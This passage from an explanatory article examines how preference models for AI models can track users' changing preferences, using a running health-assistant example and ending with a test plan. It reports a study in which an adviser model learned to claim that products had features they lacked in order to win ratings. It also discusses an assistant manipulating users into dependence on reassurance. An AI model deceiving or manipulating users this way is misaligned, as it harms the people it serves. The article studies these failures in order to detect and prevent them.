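When preferences changed suddenly, the advantage over methods that ignore time reached 20 points. It was largest when the change came late and affected most comparisons. After a change at step 81, 20% of the data reflect the current preferences, but a discount of 0.95 gives that 20% about 65% of the weight. Writing the time step into each question made no meaningful difference.

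Non-Stationary DPO performed as well as ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed, and Son and colleagues conclude that a company can safely use it without knowing whether preferences have drifted. This is probably true for large datasets. A discount of 0.95 reduces 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps to an effective sample of nearly 4,000, which is still plenty, but it would reduce one user's 100 choices to about 39.

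The experiments also posed an easier problem than tracking a person's preferences. Preferences had stopped changing before each test, so none of the tests measured the lag during a change. For the switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the change, which a company often wouldn't know. Replacing American opinions with German ones is more like a change of customers than one person changing their mind.

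### Later work on continual updates

Since then, researchers have tested models that update as people use them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that learned from 1,500 user interactions, with a new preference introduced every 500. It picked up each new preference without losing the earlier ones. But the three preferences were compatible, like wanting answers to be both short and polite. A user who stops wanting candid answers and starts wanting soothing ones needs the model to replace one preference with another.

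*ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) uses a small model to rate how satisfied people sound in their replies, then trains a second model on those ratings. It mixes old data into the updates to keep the second model from forgetting. In a test that introduced new preferences every 500 steps, the second model's scores fell as intended when an old preference began to receive negative feedback. But a pleased reply, like a thumbs-up, is weak evidence that the answer was good.

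An assistant can also hide a change in the user's preferences by never offering the alternative. *PREFER* (2026) tests a system that summarises product reviews while a simulated user's interest moves from one aspect of the product to another. Both versions lagged behind the change, but the one that selected its evidence partly at random recovered better. Similarly, if the health assistant gives only soothing answers, it may never learn that the user wants candid ones again, so it should occasionally offer both kinds.

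The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) expresses the general problem as a loss to minimise:

loss on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier behaviour − credit for remembering past preferences.

The larger λ is, the less the old behaviour changes. A single λ is too crude for the health assistant, because its warnings about dangerous symptoms should be hard to change but its tone should be easy to change.

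### Inferring preferences from a few recent choices

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn a task from examples in its input without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this ability to predict a person's next choice from their recent ones. The company could give such a transformer the user's latest choices instead of updating the stored preference model.

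They prove that a simplified, one-layer transformer given only which options people chose can keep mispredicting some people, however many choices it is given. They attribute this to a lack of information in the choices, but their theorem shows only that one fixed linear calculation can't turn everyone's choices into the right scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choices contain the information, since someone who chooses candour 70% of the time has a different gap between the options' scores than someone who chooses it 90% of the time. Ordinary statistical fitting could recover the gap from enough choices.

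Their remedy is to add response times. In their model of decision-making, evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds, so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster. This gives

gap = average choice / (2 × average response time),

where a candid choice counts as +1 and a soothing one as −1. In January, the user's average choice is 0.4. If their average time is 0.236 in the model's units, the gap is 0.85. Someone with no preference would take 0.25, only slightly longer, so times add little when preferences are weak. They should help more when someone nearly always makes the same choice. Gaps of 4 and 6 both produce that choice at least 98% of the time, but the average times are 0.12 and 0.08.

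The researchers tested the idea with GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated people and on 42 real participants who had chosen between pairs of foods.

| People the model had to predict | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, new to the model, with 4 example choices | 58.1% | 60.5% |
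| Real, new to the model, with 16 example choices | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped considerably with unfamiliar simulated people and modestly with real ones. The experiment tested the method on new people, so using it to track changes in one person is still a proposal. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect. With the health assistant, a long pause might mean only that the candid answer was longer or that the user was tired. Sixteen choices are also very few. If a user chooses candour 40% of the time, chance alone would typically shift the share in a sample that size by about 12 percentage points.

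### Asking again after the consequences

Users usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks for a rating right after a conversation and again when a related email suggests that the user has acted on the answer. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

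Ratings of trust changed in 40 conversations, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Trust was the only one of five qualities to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not have been significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. If the first ratings were mostly high, random error would also have produced more falls than rises. Most of the conversations were about homework, and the researchers can't rule out hindsight bias. They propose that developers use delayed ratings, but they didn't train an assistant on them.

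In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on judgements made after simulated consequences. In one experiment, a language model advised customers played by a larger language model. The customers wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. When they rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but the real value of their purchases became negative, because the adviser learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they rated it after finding out whether the product met their needs, both rose. Liang and colleagues also report better purchases and higher satisfaction in a study with real people.

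The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the adviser said about the product. What an adviser says about a television can raise a customer's expectations without changing the television's resolution.

This corrects false beliefs better than it corrects changed wants. The simulated customers wanted the same feature throughout, but a user of the health assistant who has come to value help less may still approve of the soothing answers in hindsight. Some medical consequences also take years to appear, so the company can't always wait for them.

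### Fast tracking also follows manipulation

A doctor might honestly inform one user while the assistant manipulates another. If both users make the same choices on the same dates, any method that learns only from dated choices will produce the same model for both, and making the model more accurate won't help tell them apart. Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important, so their method takes for granted which preferences to serve.

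Faster updating also makes the model more sensitive to brief manipulation. If an assistant frightens its users for four periods, those periods make up 59% of the average with a discount of 0.8 and 19% with a discount of 0.95. Slower updating gives the company more time to notice the manipulation, but it delays the model's response to legitimate changes just as much, and the model will still eventually follow the manipulated preference if the influence continues.

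Manipulation can even make a user's choices easier to predict. Suppose a user chooses candour over reassurance 40% of the time, with no visible pattern. The best guess is always reassurance, which is wrong 40% of the time. If the assistant makes the user so dependent on reassurance that they choose candour only 5% of the time, the same guess is wrong only 5% of the time. The company would see accuracy rise from 60% to 95%, although it would be serving the user worse.

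### A test plan

Before it sees any results, the company should decide what would stop an update. A rule set in advance makes it harder to do what OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, when it let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts.

To measure error against time since training, the company freezes the June model and tests it on new choices every month. Slips also cause errors, so it shows the user some comparisons twice in each session. Let s be the slip rate and q the share of comparisons in which the model has the user's preference right. If slips are independent of the model's mistakes,

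error = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s).

| Month | Answers that differ within a session | Slip rate | Model's error | Preferences the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 18% | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| September | 26% | 15% | 22% | 90% |
| December | 26% | 15% | 30% | 79% |

By September the error has risen only because the user answers less carefully, so retraining would mostly fit the model to noise. By December the model no longer matches some of the user's preferences. Keswani and colleagues found that error grew within days for some participants in the kidney study, so the company shouldn't assume that a model stays accurate between yearly updates.

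The health company should also check that its model doesn't treat a bad week as a lasting change. *AdaHome* (2026) tests smart-home assistants separately on stable routines, temporary deviations and lasting changes. One system that looked up stored preferences took two turns on average to settle on a new preference, but adapted successfully in only 30% of cases. The company should therefore report how often its model adapts correctly as well as how fast.

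None of this shows whether the assistant caused the change, so the company also needs to compare users with the randomly assigned group still waiting for the assistant. It should ask both groups to judge stored answers again once the consequences are clear. If only the users approve, the assistant may have influenced their later judgement too.

| Finding | What it suggests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
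| The new model predicts fresh choices no better than the old one | The update fitted noise | Stop and keep the old model |
| Answers differ no more between months than within a session | No detectable change of preference | Stop and collect more choices |
| The waiting group changed about as much as users, and both approve later | The change probably had other causes | Adopt the update |
| Users changed much more than the waiting group | The assistant probably influenced them | Stop until the company has reviewed how it did so and whether users endorse the change |
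| Users approve at once but not later | They expected better consequences than they got | Stop and train on the later judgements |
| The updated assistant leaves out something that needs treatment | Tracking has put users at risk | Stop, whatever the other results |

With 400 people in each group, a difference of 5 points would be within sampling error, but it would not rule out the assistant's influence. So the company may need larger groups before it adopts the update.

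In the running example, the figure fell by 30 points for users and by 8 for the waiting group, so the company should stop. Until the review is finished, it could set the prediction at 62%, the waiting group's figure, although this may be wrong for any particular user. The assistant should still give gentler answers to anyone who asks for them.

An update that passes its tests can still change users' preferences later. To check for this, the company could release it to a random tenth of users, keep the rest on the old version, and repeat the tests after a few months. If the groups' preferences have diverged by then, the new version has influenced its users, and the company should review that change before releasing it more widely.
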